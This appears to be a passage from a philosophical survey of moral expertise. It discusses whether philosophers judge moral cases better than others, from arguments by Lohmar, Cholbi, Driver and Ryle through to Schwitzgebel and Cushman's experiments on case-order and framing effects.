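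Gesang thinks that whether there are moral experts depends on how people can justify moral judgements. On a deductive view, people justify a verdict by deriving it from a principle, so the best judge knows the right principles and is good at deriving verdicts from them. On a coherence theory, people justify a verdict by showing that it fits with the rest of their moral beliefs, which philosophers do as part of their job. Gesang finds some support for moral experts in both views. He works within a version of the coherence theory and calls moral philosophers "semi-experts".

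His case rests on the quality of philosophers' justifications and does not require that they have special access to the truth. But coherence, like consistency, does not guarantee any level of accuracy. Someone who makes a decent moral outlook more coherent will probably correct some mistakes, and philosophers may well be semi-experts in that sense. If the outlook is bad to begin with, though, making it more coherent may only make the person harder to argue with.

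### Lohmar and the prepared self

Lohmar thinks that philosophers since Singer have spent much effort on answering objections to moral expertise and rather little on the positive case for it. He suspects that people resist the idea partly because they don't want others to have a claim to overrule them. So he starts with a person whose superior judgement nobody resents, namely oneself at a later date. His argument runs as follows:

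1. People who face an important moral decision, and are unsure of it, prepare before they decide.
2. Their verdict after preparing is more reliable than their first reaction.
3. Moral philosophers have prepared in similar ways for moral questions in general, and have further advantages that ordinary preparation lacks.
4. So philosophers are at least as reliable on moral questions in general as a prepared person is on the question she prepared for.
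5. So philosophers are significantly more reliable on moral questions than the average person.

Someone wondering whether it is morally acceptable to take a certain job might find out what the firm does, think about similar cases, ask herself whether the salary is swaying her, and talk to people whose judgement she respects. She does all this because she expects it to improve her verdict. Afterwards she can often see what was wrong with her first reaction, and an outsider would probably agree with her. If she ends up less sure than she began, Lohmar still counts that as progress, because her earlier confidence was naive.

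Expecting to improve does not prove that one has improved, since a man who reads his horoscope before every big decision also expects it to help. Lohmar answers that the woman can point to particular gains, such as noticing a consideration she had missed or correcting a bias. That seems a good answer, and few people who reject step 2 act as if they reject it.

Step 4 is easier to doubt. The woman prepared for the question she then answered, whereas philosophers prepare mostly for general ones. By Sunday evening Nadia may have spent two days thinking about whether she should report Tom. The lecturer has studied loyalty and honesty for years, but she has thought about Tom for only ten minutes and has never met Priya. Philosophers are better prepared when other people ask a general question that they have studied, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat. Lohmar observes that they often spend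 longer on such questions than even people with a personal interest in them. His argument therefore gives more reason to trust philosophers on general questions than on particular cases. It also compares them with the average person, who has not prepared, so their advantage over someone who has prepared may be smaller.

Lohmar's second argument is a thought experiment. He imagines an average person who wants to know how much she ought to give to charity, and gives her a philosopher's advantages one at a time. He supposes she already knows as much as philosophers do about charities and how well they work, so that her answer can't improve just because she learns more facts.

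First she gets time. She used to think about the question in spare moments, and now she can give it some of the best hours of her week. She finds new considerations and checks herself for bias, but each further hour soon helps less. Next she gets the literature and the skill to assess it. She reads Singer's argument about the pond, several criticisms and revisions of it, and perhaps an argument that giving is less demanding than most people think. Last she gets colleagues, who raise objections and make her revise her view until it withstands them. Lohmar finds it highly plausible that each addition makes her significantly more reliable. She now has all of a philosopher's relevant traits, so if she judges better than she used to, philosophers judge better than the average person.

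Lohmar accepts that someone can be better than average without being good enough to count as an expert. In a population so biased that it does much worse than chance on moral questions, a person who did only slightly worse than chance would be far ahead of her neighbours, but she would not be an expert. Lohmar therefore requires experts to reach some absolute level as well. He prefers to require that they do significantly better than chance, rather than set a fixed figure, and chance varies with the question. Nadia has three options, so she would pick the right one a third of the time by rolling a die. He then argues that ordinary people do at least somewhat better than chance on moral questions, so anyone significantly better than they are will plausibly be good enough.

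Lohmar acknowledges that this is not conclusive. He also grants that philosophers may be less reliable in ethics than doctors and engineers are in their own fields, and suggests that their reliability is closer to that of economists and psychologists. This matters to anyone who wants advice. If the average person is right 55% of the time on some class of yes-or-no questions and philosophers are right 65% of the time, philosophers have a real advantage, but a person who believes whatever a philosopher tells her will still be wrong about one time in three.

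### Cholbi on knowing the correct theory

Singer and Lohmar treat knowledge of moral theories as one of several things that help make moral verdicts more reliable. Cholbi holds that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. On his view, if utilitarianism is correct, a moral expert has to be a utilitarian and appeal to that theory when she gives advice, and if Kantianism is correct, she has to be a Kantian. He takes no position on which theory is correct or on whether there are any moral experts.

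Cholbi sets two conditions for serving as a moral expert in society. Under the epistemic condition, the expert must know significantly more about right and wrong than the presumptions that nearly everybody knows. Under the testimonial condition, other people must have good reason to trust what she tells them. A very wise hermit could meet the epistemic condition even if nobody had grounds to believe her, but she could not deserve people's trust without the knowledge. Cholbi argues that both conditions require ethical theory.

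Dien Ho, one of Cholbi's opponents, points out that quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, yet physicists are still experts. He asks why a moral expert should have to know which moral theory is true. Cholbi replies that physicists can tolerate rival theories where they predict the same observations, whereas people turn to a moral expert when they disagree about the cases themselves. He adds that a moral theory has to explain verdicts as well as predict them. Suppose it is sometimes permissible to grant a terminally ill patient's request to hasten her death. If utilitarianism is true, facts about welfare make this permissible, and an adviser who doesn't know the theory cannot explain why.

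The point about explanation shows less than Cholbi needs, because people can know a truth without knowing the theory that explains it. Cooks knew that salt dissolves in water long before chemists could explain why, and the bus driver may know which of his sisters is in the right about the will without knowing what ultimately puts her in the right.

Cholbi is more convincing about trust. The driver's family know how his advice has turned out, but a stranger doesn't. A stranger has good reason to doubt an adviser who contradicts herself, can't say why she treats similar cases differently, or can't answer simple objections. For the same reason, Cholbi thinks that particularists such as Jonathan Dancy, who deny that morality has general principles, would find it hard to show that they were experts even if they were. But he grants that supporters of rival theories may pass these tests equally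 well.

Even if Cholbi is right on every point, he has not shown that knowing ethical theory makes moral verdicts more reliable. He concludes that moral experts must be experts in theory, but it does not follow that experts in theory are moral experts, just as not every anatomist can operate even though surgeons must know anatomy.

Cholbi's view counts against most theorists. Mintz-Woo lists the families of theory that philosophers take seriously as deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics, which roughly put duties, results and character first, respectively. He also says that incompatible philosophical positions have similar levels of support. If three conflicting theories each had the support of a third of theorists, at least two thirds of theorists would hold a wrong theory, because at most one theory could be correct. By Cholbi's standard, those theorists would not be moral experts,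 however well they knew the literature.

Someone who holds the wrong ethical theory may still judge most everyday cases correctly, because rival theories agree about a great many acts. Kantians and utilitarians both condemn burglary, for example. But people ask experts for advice about cases that puzzle them, and the theories often disagree about these cases.

### Valid reasoning from a false principle

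If many theorists hold a wrong theory, it matters what good reasoning does for a person who starts from a mistake. Suppose that Ruth, who has studied philosophy, and Colin, who has not, both accept the principle that doing something to a person is not wrong if that person will never know and will lose nothing by it. They consider four cases.

- A man borrows his neighbour's ladder for an hour while she is out, and puts it back.
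- A landlord lets himself into a tenant's flat, reads her diary and leaves everything as he found it.
- A hospital porter photographs an unconscious patient for his own amusement and never shows anyone.
- A woman promises her dying father that she will scatter his ashes at sea, and puts them out with the rubbish.

The same argument is valid in each case. The other person will never know and will lose nothing, so by the principle the act is not wrong. Colin accepts this conclusion about the ladder. The other three acts disgust him and he calls them wrong, without noticing that he has contradicted his principle. Ruth sees that the principle covers all four. She has read that disgust is often only prejudice, so she discounts hers and concludes that none of the acts is wrong. Most people would say that the ladder case is harmless and the other three acts are wrong. If they are right, Ruth reasoned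 better than Colin but gave only one correct verdict, while he gave four.

A true principle would have reversed the result. In the eighteenth century, somebody as strict as Ruth who believed that suffering matters equally whoever feels it would have condemned slavery, while neighbours who professed the same belief made an exception for it. Strict reasoning therefore increases both the benefit of a good principle and the harm of a bad one. Suppose a strict reasoner is right in every case if her principle is true and in one case out of four if it is false, while a loose reasoner is right in three out of four either way. If the principle has a probability *q* of being true, the strict reasoner's expected accuracy is *q* + (1 − *q*)/4, which is higher than three quarters only if *q* is more than two thirds. These figures are invented, and different ones would move the threshold, but there will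 be one as long as the loose reasoner's accuracy lies between the strict reasoner's accuracy with a true principle and with a false one.

Ruth could also have treated the landlord as a counterexample and given up the principle, and her tutors would probably have told her to. A philosophical education teaches both moves, and logic doesn't settle which to make, just as it didn't with the respirator. Two of Singer's stories illustrate the choice. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene recalled that when he was a student, a professor assigned Singer's article on famine relief, saying that it clearly couldn't be right but that it would be interesting to work out where it went wrong. Chris Croy, a student at a community college in Missouri, read the same article and John Arthur's reply, which objected that such reasoning might require people to give away their spare organs. Croy read everything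 he could find about kidney donation and then gave a kidney to a stranger.

The professor was so sure the conclusion was false that he looked for a false premise, whereas Croy took seriously an implication that Arthur had offered as an objection. The professor and Croy may both have reasoned validly. Which of them judged better depends on whether Singer's premises are true, and a person can be skilled in argument without knowing whether they are.

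Ruth does have one advantage that the score of four to one does not measure. She knows that her principle and her disgust cannot both be right, so she is in a position to correct whichever is wrong. Colin will go on believing a false principle, and may one day apply it to a more serious matter than a ladder.

### Defending what one already believes

Whether Ruth corrects her principle depends on how she uses her skill. People tend to look for support for what they already believe (confirmation bias), and someone who is good at arguments may be especially good at finding it. Lohmar's imaginary donor gained only advantages in becoming a philosopher, but a real philosopher may also acquire a supervisor with strong views, a published position, and a reputation that depends on defending it.

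Lohmar expects philosophers to have biases, since almost everyone does. But to defeat his argument, the biases would have to be peculiar to philosophers and strong enough to cancel the benefit of their additional reflection and discussion, which he thinks is unlikely. The most plausible candidate, he says, is confirmation bias, which might affect philosophers more than other people when they think alone. But they then have to face colleagues who disagree with them, so their bias is plausibly also corrected more strongly than other people's.

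This is a good answer where colleagues disagree. A philosopher who defends eating meat will soon hear from one who thinks it wrong, but nobody in the profession will challenge an assumption that they all share. Criticism also need not change anyone's verdict, because an author can often meet an objection by adding a qualification and keeping the conclusion. Utilitarians and Kantians have criticised one another for two centuries, and both have much better arguments as a result, but they still disagree.

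Mintz-Woo believes that philosophers' biases, if they have any in their own field, affect their substantive judgements more than their skill with inferences. This fits his view that philosophers contribute valid arguments and leave the verdicts to others. If he is right, it would weaken the view that knowing ethical theory makes moral verdicts more reliable, because philosophers might produce excellent arguments for biased verdicts.

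### Which premises are empirical

Researchers can test Singer's first advantage, skill in logic, without agreeing about ethics. Mintz-Woo cites recent work by Prinzing and Vazquez in which studying philosophy predicted stronger reasoning, though an earlier review by the same researchers found that the existing evidence could not show whether philosophy improves students or attracts those who already reason well. The answer matters a great deal to the transfer claim, which is causal, but Mintz-Woo points out that it doesn't affect his own view, since good reasoners are useful wherever they got their skill. Experiments and surveys could also show whether philosophers use their skills outside the seminar, whether they resist bias better than other people, and how often criticism from colleagues changes their minds.

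Other premises look empirical but are much harder to test. Lohmar's argument works only if preparation brings people closer to the right answer and ordinary people do better than chance. An experimenter could easily find out whether people change their verdicts after a week's preparation, but the checking problem makes it hard to find out whether the new verdicts are better. Cholbi's claim that moral theories explain particular verdicts and Gesang's claim that coherence justifies them are not empirical, so philosophers can only argue about them.

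## The view that good moral judgment is a separate ability

On this view, some people reach better moral verdicts than others, and knowing ethical theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing so. The bus driver judges well without theory, while the lecturer, who knows plenty of it, may be no better than her students at deciding whom to forgive. Some good judges may have read Kant, and reading him may even have helped them, but on this view their ability does not consist in what they read.

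### Speakers, grammarians and poets

In *Moral Expertise*, Driver (2014) traces some of the disagreement about moral experts to a failure to distinguish different kinds of expert. Expert judges are especially good at reaching correct moral judgements, expert practitioners act well more than others do, and expert analysts have more insight into the nature of morality. As Cholbi recounts, Driver compares them with people who speak a language fluently, know its grammar, or write compelling poetry in it. These talents are only contingently related, so a grammarian may not speak fluently, and a child who does may be unable to explain the rules.

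The comparison with language fits analysts better than it fits people who judge well or people who act well. Someone who speaks a language fluently can usually also tell whether a sentence in it is correct, and doesn't say "I goed" out of laziness. In morality, it is easier to judge well without acting well. A bus driver can know he ought to visit his mother and still not go.

Driver also holds that expertise is contrastive, meaning that a person is an expert only relative to some comparison group. A solicitor who has seen hundreds of families fight over wills may be an expert on such quarrels compared with her clients, but not compared with other solicitors. Likewise, the claim that philosophers are moral experts might be true if they are compared with first-year students but false if they are compared with experienced social workers. People who argue about this claim without naming the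 comparison group may not disagree, because they may have different groups in mind.

Her account draws on psychological work in which experts act and judge more or less automatically. She cites Jeremy Bentham, who described in detail how to measure the pleasures and pains an act would cause, but conceded that nobody should be expected to go through the whole process before every moral judgement. Even he, then, relied on something quicker for most occasions. But an automatic judgement isn't necessarily right, since a bigot can react as quickly as a good person.

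### Ryle on forgetting right and wrong

Ryle was one of the sceptics Driver set out to answer. His argument starts from an imaginary exchange, which Doyle (2020) quotes in *Remembering what is right*. Someone asks a man whether he knows the difference between right and wrong, and he replies that he once learned it but has forgotten it. Ryle finds this ridiculous and asks why, since people forget plenty of other important things. If telling right from wrong were a skill, it ought to get rusty, as a person's Latin does.

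Ryle explained this by the link with caring, which Singer disputed. In Ryle's view, a man whose Latin gets rusty has only lost some equipment, but one who loses this "inculcated caring" has himself changed. Singer took Ryle to be denying that this is knowledge at all. But according to *An Inculcated Caring* (2022), Ryle counted it as a third kind of knowledge, not reducible to knowing facts or knowing how to do things.

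Educated taste was the closest comparison Ryle could find for knowing right from wrong, since it would be odd for someone to know good wine from bad and not care which he drank. But Ars Docendi's *Understanding Understanding*, a teacher's summary of Ryle's essay, explains that he would not call conscience a form of connoisseurship, because connoisseurs are few and we expect everyone to know right from wrong.

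Doyle thinks that Ryle overstates his case. He imagines a shopper who reaches for a steak when it occurs to him that eating meat is wrong. The shopper no longer remembers why he came to believe this and feels nothing about it. He still remembers the moral claim, but he could just as well have forgotten it. Doyle suggests that we hesitate to call this genuine moral knowledge because the shopper doesn't care. McGrath (2019), in *Moral Knowledge*, goes further and argues that people can lose moral knowledge in all the ways they lose other knowledge, including by forgetting it.

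The comparison with language gives a different answer. Almost everyone in a country speaks its language, but some people speak it much better than others, so there can be experts in an ability that everybody has to some degree. People also do not get rusty in their mother tongue while they live among its speakers, because they use it every day, and the same might be true of knowing right from wrong. Ryle would not have accepted this last point, because he thought the very idea of forgetting the difference between right and wrong was absurd, not just unlikely for someone who got regular practice.

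Even if Ryle was right about that, his argument shows at most that there are no experts in caring about right and wrong. Some people may still be better than others at telling right from wrong in a hard case. Nadia and the manager she is covering for may care equally about fairness, but perhaps only one of them would notice that Priya might take the blame for Tom's claims.

### Keeping score

The philosopher Robert Burch compared morality to tennis and music, where Driver compared it to language. He observed that moral philosophers are, unsurprisingly, experts in moral theory, just as there are experts in the theory of tennis or of music. He asked whether morality also has anyone who corresponds to the expert player or the violinist. An unsophisticated person might suggest confessors, counsellors and perhaps psychiatrists, but most of them would say that their expertise was instead in divinity,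 marital advice or emotional disorders. Burch examined the arguments of Socrates, Kant and Ryle against moral experts and still found much to be said for the unsophisticated answer.

It is easy to believe that someone can play tennis well without knowing the theory, because matches have winners. A woman who beats everyone at her club can clearly play, even if she has never read a coaching manual. A marriage counsellor has no such results. If we counted the couples who stay together, we would credit her with a success whenever she persuaded someone to stay with a violent husband. Scoring her properly runs into the checking problem, because we would already have to know which marriages ought to last.

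Usage settles what is correct in a language, roughly as the scoreboard settles who wins at tennis. One phrase Driver mentions, "just between you and I", breaks a rule of grammar, but many English speakers accept it. If they all adopted it, anyone who still objected would eventually be mistaken about English. Morality does not seem to work like this. Even if everyone in Nadia's office regards padded taxi claims as a perk, the claims may still be dishonest. Someone who thinks that morality is just what a society accepts could apply the comparison with language fully to morality. But they would then have to conclude that the first people to object to slavery in a slave-owning society were bad moral judges, in the way that someone who uses words as nobody else does is a bad speaker.

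Driver says that expertise requires some standard for assessing judgements, but that the standard need not be truth. It would be enough to assess them as "appropriate" or "inappropriate". This lets her defend moral expertise without first refuting philosophers such as J. L. Mackie, who held that all positive moral claims are false. But it leaves open what makes a moral judgement appropriate and how an onlooker could find out.

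The violinist is a better model than the tennis player because violinists mostly don't win or lose. We learn how good they are from other musicians and practised listeners, who sometimes disagree. David Hume defended this sort of authority in an essay on taste, using a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The others laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key proves that both men had fine palates, but not that the wine was good.

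### Judgements smaller than a verdict

Moral judgement may have keys too, though not for whole verdicts. Karen Jones and François Schroeter reject the usual focus on all-things-considered verdicts in debates about moral expertise, and there is a good case for agreeing with them. A verdict about Tom depends on many smaller judgements, such as whether he meant to deceive anyone, whether Nadia's silence would betray Priya, and whether his offer to repay the money is remorse or a manoeuvre. Someone can be excellent at these and still often get the verdict wrong. Suppose a verdict rests on five smaller judgements, a mistake in any of them spoils it, and a person gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the rest. Her verdicts will be right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Real mistakes sometimes cancel out or don't matter, but a test of verdicts alone could easily miss how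 good she is at the smaller judgements.

Expertise in narrower judgements would be familiar. A teacher may quickly see that a joke has humiliated a boy who is laughing along with it. A shop steward may recognise that an apology is really an excuse. Neither needs a view about euthanasia or income tax, and the teacher might be bad at recognising excuses. This fits Driver's claim that expertise belongs to particular domains, although the domains here are kinds of consideration, such as cruelty or remorse, rather than subjects such as war or accounting.

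These judgements are also easier to check. The boy may tell his mother that evening how he felt. If Tom repays the money and then pads his next claim, the steward was right about the apology. Somebody still has to make a moral judgement about whether humiliating the boy was cruel or only clumsy, but people who disagree about the major ethical theories will often agree about that.

Narrower expertise may also make deference easier to accept. Sreenivasen (2023) rejects the objection that there are no moral experts to defer to, and argues that deference on matters of virtue is easier to defend than moral deference in general. Someone might then defer to a conspicuously kind friend about what kindness requires, but not about anything else. This would be of limited help to Nadia, because the kindest person she knows may give her excellent advice about what kindness to Tom requires that conflicts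 with equally excellent advice from the most honest person she knows about what honesty requires.

### What most people have picked up

Priaulx and colleagues think the debate went wrong because participants assumed that only a few people can be experts in anything. Since ordinary people clearly have some grasp of morality, this assumption seems to force a choice between calling everyone an expert and calling no one an expert. They think this is how Archard came to deny philosophers an expertise that he then partly granted them.

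They instead use an account by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who define experts in an activity as people who have its tacit knowledge. This is knowledge that people use without putting it into words, and could not fully put into words if they tried, such as how to walk along a crowded pavement. People acquire it by spending time with others who have it. Nearly everybody in Britain acquires English this way, so speaking English is a ubiquitous expertise there but a specialist one in Spain.

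Priaulx and colleagues apply this to morality. They argue that good moral judgement depends on the ability to decide what to do with one's knowledge of a moral question, and that most people acquire a good deal of this ability in ordinary life. Being a moral philosopher is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good moral judgement. Public committees and other bodies that deliberate about ethics require a further specialist expertise, which members acquire by taking part. A philosopher who joins one can point out inconsistencies from the start but has to learn the rest in the same way as other members. Priaulx and colleagues insist that none of this makes everyone's moral judgements equally good.

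They are surely right that most adults have a large moral competence that usually goes unnoticed. But verdict expertise requires being markedly more reliable than most people, so a competence that most people share cannot be verdict expertise. They explain where good judgement might come from, but say much less about who has more of it.

A further difficulty is that immersion in a community teaches people to judge as its members do, and whether this improves their moral judgment depends on the community. Collins spent three decades talking to gravitational-wave physicists and learned to discuss parts of their subject so well that his conversation became indistinguishable from theirs, although he could not do the physics. Passing for a member of a group is a fair test of whether someone has absorbed its tacit knowledge. But if the same test measured moral expertise, a newcomer to a plantation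 colony who learned to judge exactly as the planters did would count as a moral expert.

### Judges who cannot say why

If good judgement is largely tacit, a good judge may be unable to explain her verdicts, and this is the most serious objection to relying on such people. Chick sexers sort day-old chicks into males and females at great speed, and many of them find it hard to say how they can tell. Hatcheries can still rely on them, because within a few weeks anyone can see which chicks were male and check the sorting. There is no similar check when Julie shrugs and says that it is just the right thing to do, so a stranger cannot tell her from somebody who is merely confident.

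Cholbi, who thinks that moral experts need theory, adds that people tend to consult an expert when their own intuitions have failed them, and that they then lack an understanding of why. Bina and colleagues also see a danger to other people. Someone who cannot justify her conduct may just be very good at following her society's code, including the parts that later generations will be ashamed of. When others disagree with her about values, she can only repeat her view, and the dispute becomes one about who has more authority.

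Part of the answer is that good judges can usually say something about their reasons. In the original example, Julie might also say that it would be unkind not to help. This gives the listener a reason he can assess for himself, even though it is not a theory. Similarly, the bus driver may have no theory of fair inheritance, but when his sisters quarrel over the will, he can ask which of them gave up her job to nurse their father, and a sister who sees why that matters does not need to defer to him.

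People can also learn from what good judges do, a reply that Bina and colleagues take from Sliwa. Some people guide others by their behaviour rather than by what they tell them, which gives learners a standard to measure themselves against and perhaps the motivation to keep trying. But the lesson of an example can be unclear. A boy who hears Julie assure a widow that her husband felt no pain, when Julie knows that he did, might learn to be gentle with the bereaved, or that it is all right to lie when the truth is awkward.

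Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described how a learner might get past this stage. A child begins with a rule, such as never to lie, and then learns exceptions, such as when the truth would seriously hurt someone. With enough practice, she responds to familiar situations without consulting any rule and falls back on principles only in new ones. If this is right, the best teacher for a beginner may be someone a few steps ahead who still remembers the rules, and a person who seems to make moral judgments without principles may have had some once.

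Articulate experts have a similar problem. Bina and colleagues report that, according to several epistemologists, one person cannot give another moral understanding just by telling her things, because understanding requires an ability to connect considerations and apply them, and words cannot convey abilities. If the lecturer gives Nadia six good reasons, she still has to see for herself how much each one matters in Tom's case, and she may be no better at that than before.

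These replies are more successful on how to learn from a good judge than on how to find one. A stranger can check an adviser's reasons for contradictions, but Julie gives few reasons. Only people who have known her for years have much evidence of how good her judgment is. Still, most people choose whom to confide in this way, and it is probably better than choosing at random.

### Different experts for different jobs

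Bina and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to look for a single kind of moral expert. They distinguish epistemic authorities, who understand moral questions better than most people and can advise on them, from skilled agents, who reliably act well. They base this distinction on what each kind can do for a community. When somebody faces an unusual decision with strong reasons on both sides, an adviser can help by setting out the options and what each would involve. For learning to be a decent parent or neighbour over many years, it helps more to know someone who does it well. People can be good advisers without being skilled agents themselves, and skilled agents don't need to know any philosophy.

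Some philosophers, including Julia Annas, hold that a moral expert must both act well and be able to explain why. Bina and colleagues reply that such people are welcome, but that if only they counted as experts, there would be very few experts to consult. This reply seems right as far as it goes.

But their two kinds leave out the person many advice-seekers hope to find. The authorities they describe, like Mintz-Woo's Weak Moral Experts, can improve other people's understanding of a question without knowing the correct answer. Their skilled agents are at their best in ordinary situations, where people largely agree about what acting well involves. Nadia's situation is unusual for her, and by Friday she will need more than a list of options. She wants someone who will tell her whether to report Tom and will probably be right. Driver's expert judge can do this, but neither a clear account of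 the considerations nor a blameless private life shows that a person has that ability.

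## Whether trained philosophers judge cases better than other people

Because of the checking problem, researchers cannot simply mark philosophers' and other people's answers to the same moral cases. They have instead run a more modest test, in which they change a detail that cannot matter morally, such as which of two cases comes first, and see whether people's verdicts change.

### Finding errors without the answers

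Suppose a researcher randomly divides a large group of people in half, gives both halves the same description of an act, and asks whether the act is wrong. One half reads the description on white paper and the other on yellow. Of those with white paper, 70% call the act wrong, but only 50% of those with yellow paper do. Because a random division makes the two halves much alike, the paper must have caused the difference. At least a fifth of these people would therefore have given a different verdict on paper of the other colour, and one of each person's two verdicts would have been false. The researcher can conclude this without knowing which verdict is correct or who gave the wrong one.

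If the colour made no difference, she would learn much less, because consistent verdicts can still be wrong. The magistrate whom hunger does not affect can still judge cases wrongly. So these experiments can count against someone's verdict expertise but cannot establish it.

The early experiments tested people without philosophical training and found that irrelevant details often changed their intuitions, the immediate verdicts people reach on a case before they reason about it. One such detail is the order in which cases are presented, and *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes its effect as well established in the psychology of moral decisions. Many philosophers replied that such results are no evidence about professionals, just as the public's poor intuitions about infinite series are no reason to distrust mathematicians. This reply became known as the expertise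 defence. Tobia et al. point out that it works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors.

The transfer claim could be true even if the expertise defence is false, because study might improve people's verdicts at a later stage of their reasoning. But it would be surprising if training did not change their first reactions to moral cases at all.

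### The order of two trolley cases

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and with people outside universities. Its best-known pair of cases comes from the trolley problem. In Switch, the usual version, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad, and the researchers counted how many gave the two acts the same rating.

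| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a competence or specialism in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People have fairly firm opinions about pushing the man, but not about turning the switch. If they have just condemned the push, they tend to rate the switch lower to match. Having just approved of the switch doesn't usually lead them to approve of the push, so they rate the two acts differently. The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. The 91 philosophers in the last row showed the largest shift, though the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Philosophers also did no better on two other kinds of case, one about moral luck (a drunk driver hits a tree, or a girl) and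 one about acts and omissions (someone snatches a life vest from a drowning person, or fails to offer his own).

After judging the cases, the philosophers answered questions about principles. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers have discussed for centuries, holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to harm them as a foreseen side effect. It would explain why pushing the man is worse than turning the switch, since only the push uses the man to stop the boxcar. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first, compared with 46% after reading Push first. When the order of the moral luck cases worked in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

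The order of the cases did not push non-philosophers' opinions of the doctrine in this direction. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them did not see how it related to the cases. The philosophers did, and adjusted their opinions of it to suit the verdicts they had just given. Schwitzgebel suggests that philosophical skill here amounts to skill in finding principles to justify verdicts already reached. If so, the philosophers' theoretical expertise was real but made matters slightly worse, because the order of the cases affected their principles as well as their verdicts.

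### More time, more expertise

Defenders of philosophers could still say that the participants answered too fast, or that real specialists would do better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested both suggestions in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialised in ethics.

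The researchers told half the participants, chosen at random, to reflect. These participants had to wait at least fifteen seconds before each answer, and the researchers asked them to think about arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. This gave philosophers an excellent chance to guard against the effects being tested, since anyone who knows the literature can guess what will follow a case about a runaway boxcar. All participants read Switch. Half also read Push, and the other half read a new case, Drop, in which a lever drops a man through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path, so nobody has to touch him.

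Across all participants, the average rating for turning the switch was 3.2 when the case came first and 4.2 when it came second. A rating of 4 meant neither good nor bad, so reading another case first shifted the average judgment from mildly good to very slightly bad. Ratings of Push and Drop shifted less, by 0.3 and 0.5 points.

When the ethics specialists read Switch first, 26% of them rated the two acts the same, and when they read it second, 56% did. The rest rated pushing or dropping the man as worse. If it really is worse, 74% of the specialists who read Switch first were right, but only 44% of those who read it second. If the two acts are morally equal, 26% of the first group were right and 56% of the second. Either way, the order of the cases changed the proportion who were right by 30 percentage points. If the groups were the same size, the specialists' average accuracy was 59% if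 pushing or dropping the man is worse and 41% if the acts are equal.

Only 99 specialists gave usable answers to both cases, so the true shift could easily be fifteen points larger or smaller. The other philosophers shifted by ten points, from 42% to 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, particularly as the researchers made many such comparisons, so it is weak evidence that specialising in ethics did harm. But they found no sign that specialising helped, and that in itself counts against the expertise defence.

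Reflection did not reduce the effect of case order either, although it did change people's verdicts. People in the reflective group took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49, and 39% of them rated the two acts the same, compared with 54% of the others. Philosophers who said they knew the trolley problem, had expertise on it or had already held a stable opinion about it were just as susceptible to the order as other philosophers.

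Schwitzgebel and Cushman calculated that, in most of these comparisons, their study had at least a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between philosophers and non-philosophers, so the lack of a difference there is unlikely to be due to a small sample. One analysis showed a slight trend in the philosophers' favour, but it was not statistically significant.

### Saved or dead

The same participants also read about a disease that would kill 800 people unless the authorities did something. A safe programme would save 200 of them. A risky one had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under the safe programme. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this kind of puzzle famous, and many philosophers know it.

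Among philosophers who saw such a case first, 32% chose the risky programme when the wording was about people being saved, and 79% when it was about people dying. For the non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%. The change in wording shifted the philosophers' choices by 47 points and the non-philosophers' by 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These numbers are dramatic, but they are weaker evidence of error than the boxcar ratings. Both programmes save 200 people on average. Someone who thinks them equally good still has to choose one, and makes no mistake if the wording decides which. Participants rating the boxcar cases didn't have to choose, because they could give both acts the same number.

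The psychologist David Mandel has suggested another innocent explanation. If people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", they have good reason to prefer the safe programme under the first wording and the risky one under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second puzzle people read. Instead, the second answers moved towards those that people had given under the opposite wording. Experts on framing would also have known that the researchers intended exact numbers, yet the effect was no smaller among them.

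Not every result of the earlier study held up. In 2015, philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect at nearly the same rate whichever case came first (59% with Switch first and 62% with it second). Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that this failure was not decisive, because only 66 philosophers both took part under conditions close to the original ones and had not heard of research on philosophers and trolleys. A similar effect did appear for another principle, about whether it is morally better or worse to harm one person face to face in order to help several. Of the philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said that the face-to-face way was better, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. It seems safe to conclude that order and wording affect philosophers' verdicts on cases like these, but how far they affect philosophers' principles is less certain.

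The researchers found the main result hard to believe. They still expected these effects to disappear at some level of expertise, though they had not been able to find that level. They doubted, for example, that Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose articles made the trolley problem famous, would show the effects.

### Five biases and a shark

Many things besides order and framing might distort a moral judgement. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested five factors, either different from these two or closely related to them, on expert moral philosophers and laypeople in a large, preregistered online experiment. Each participant read five scenarios in the same order. Participants were randomly assigned wordings that should either increase or reduce their agreement with a moral claim.

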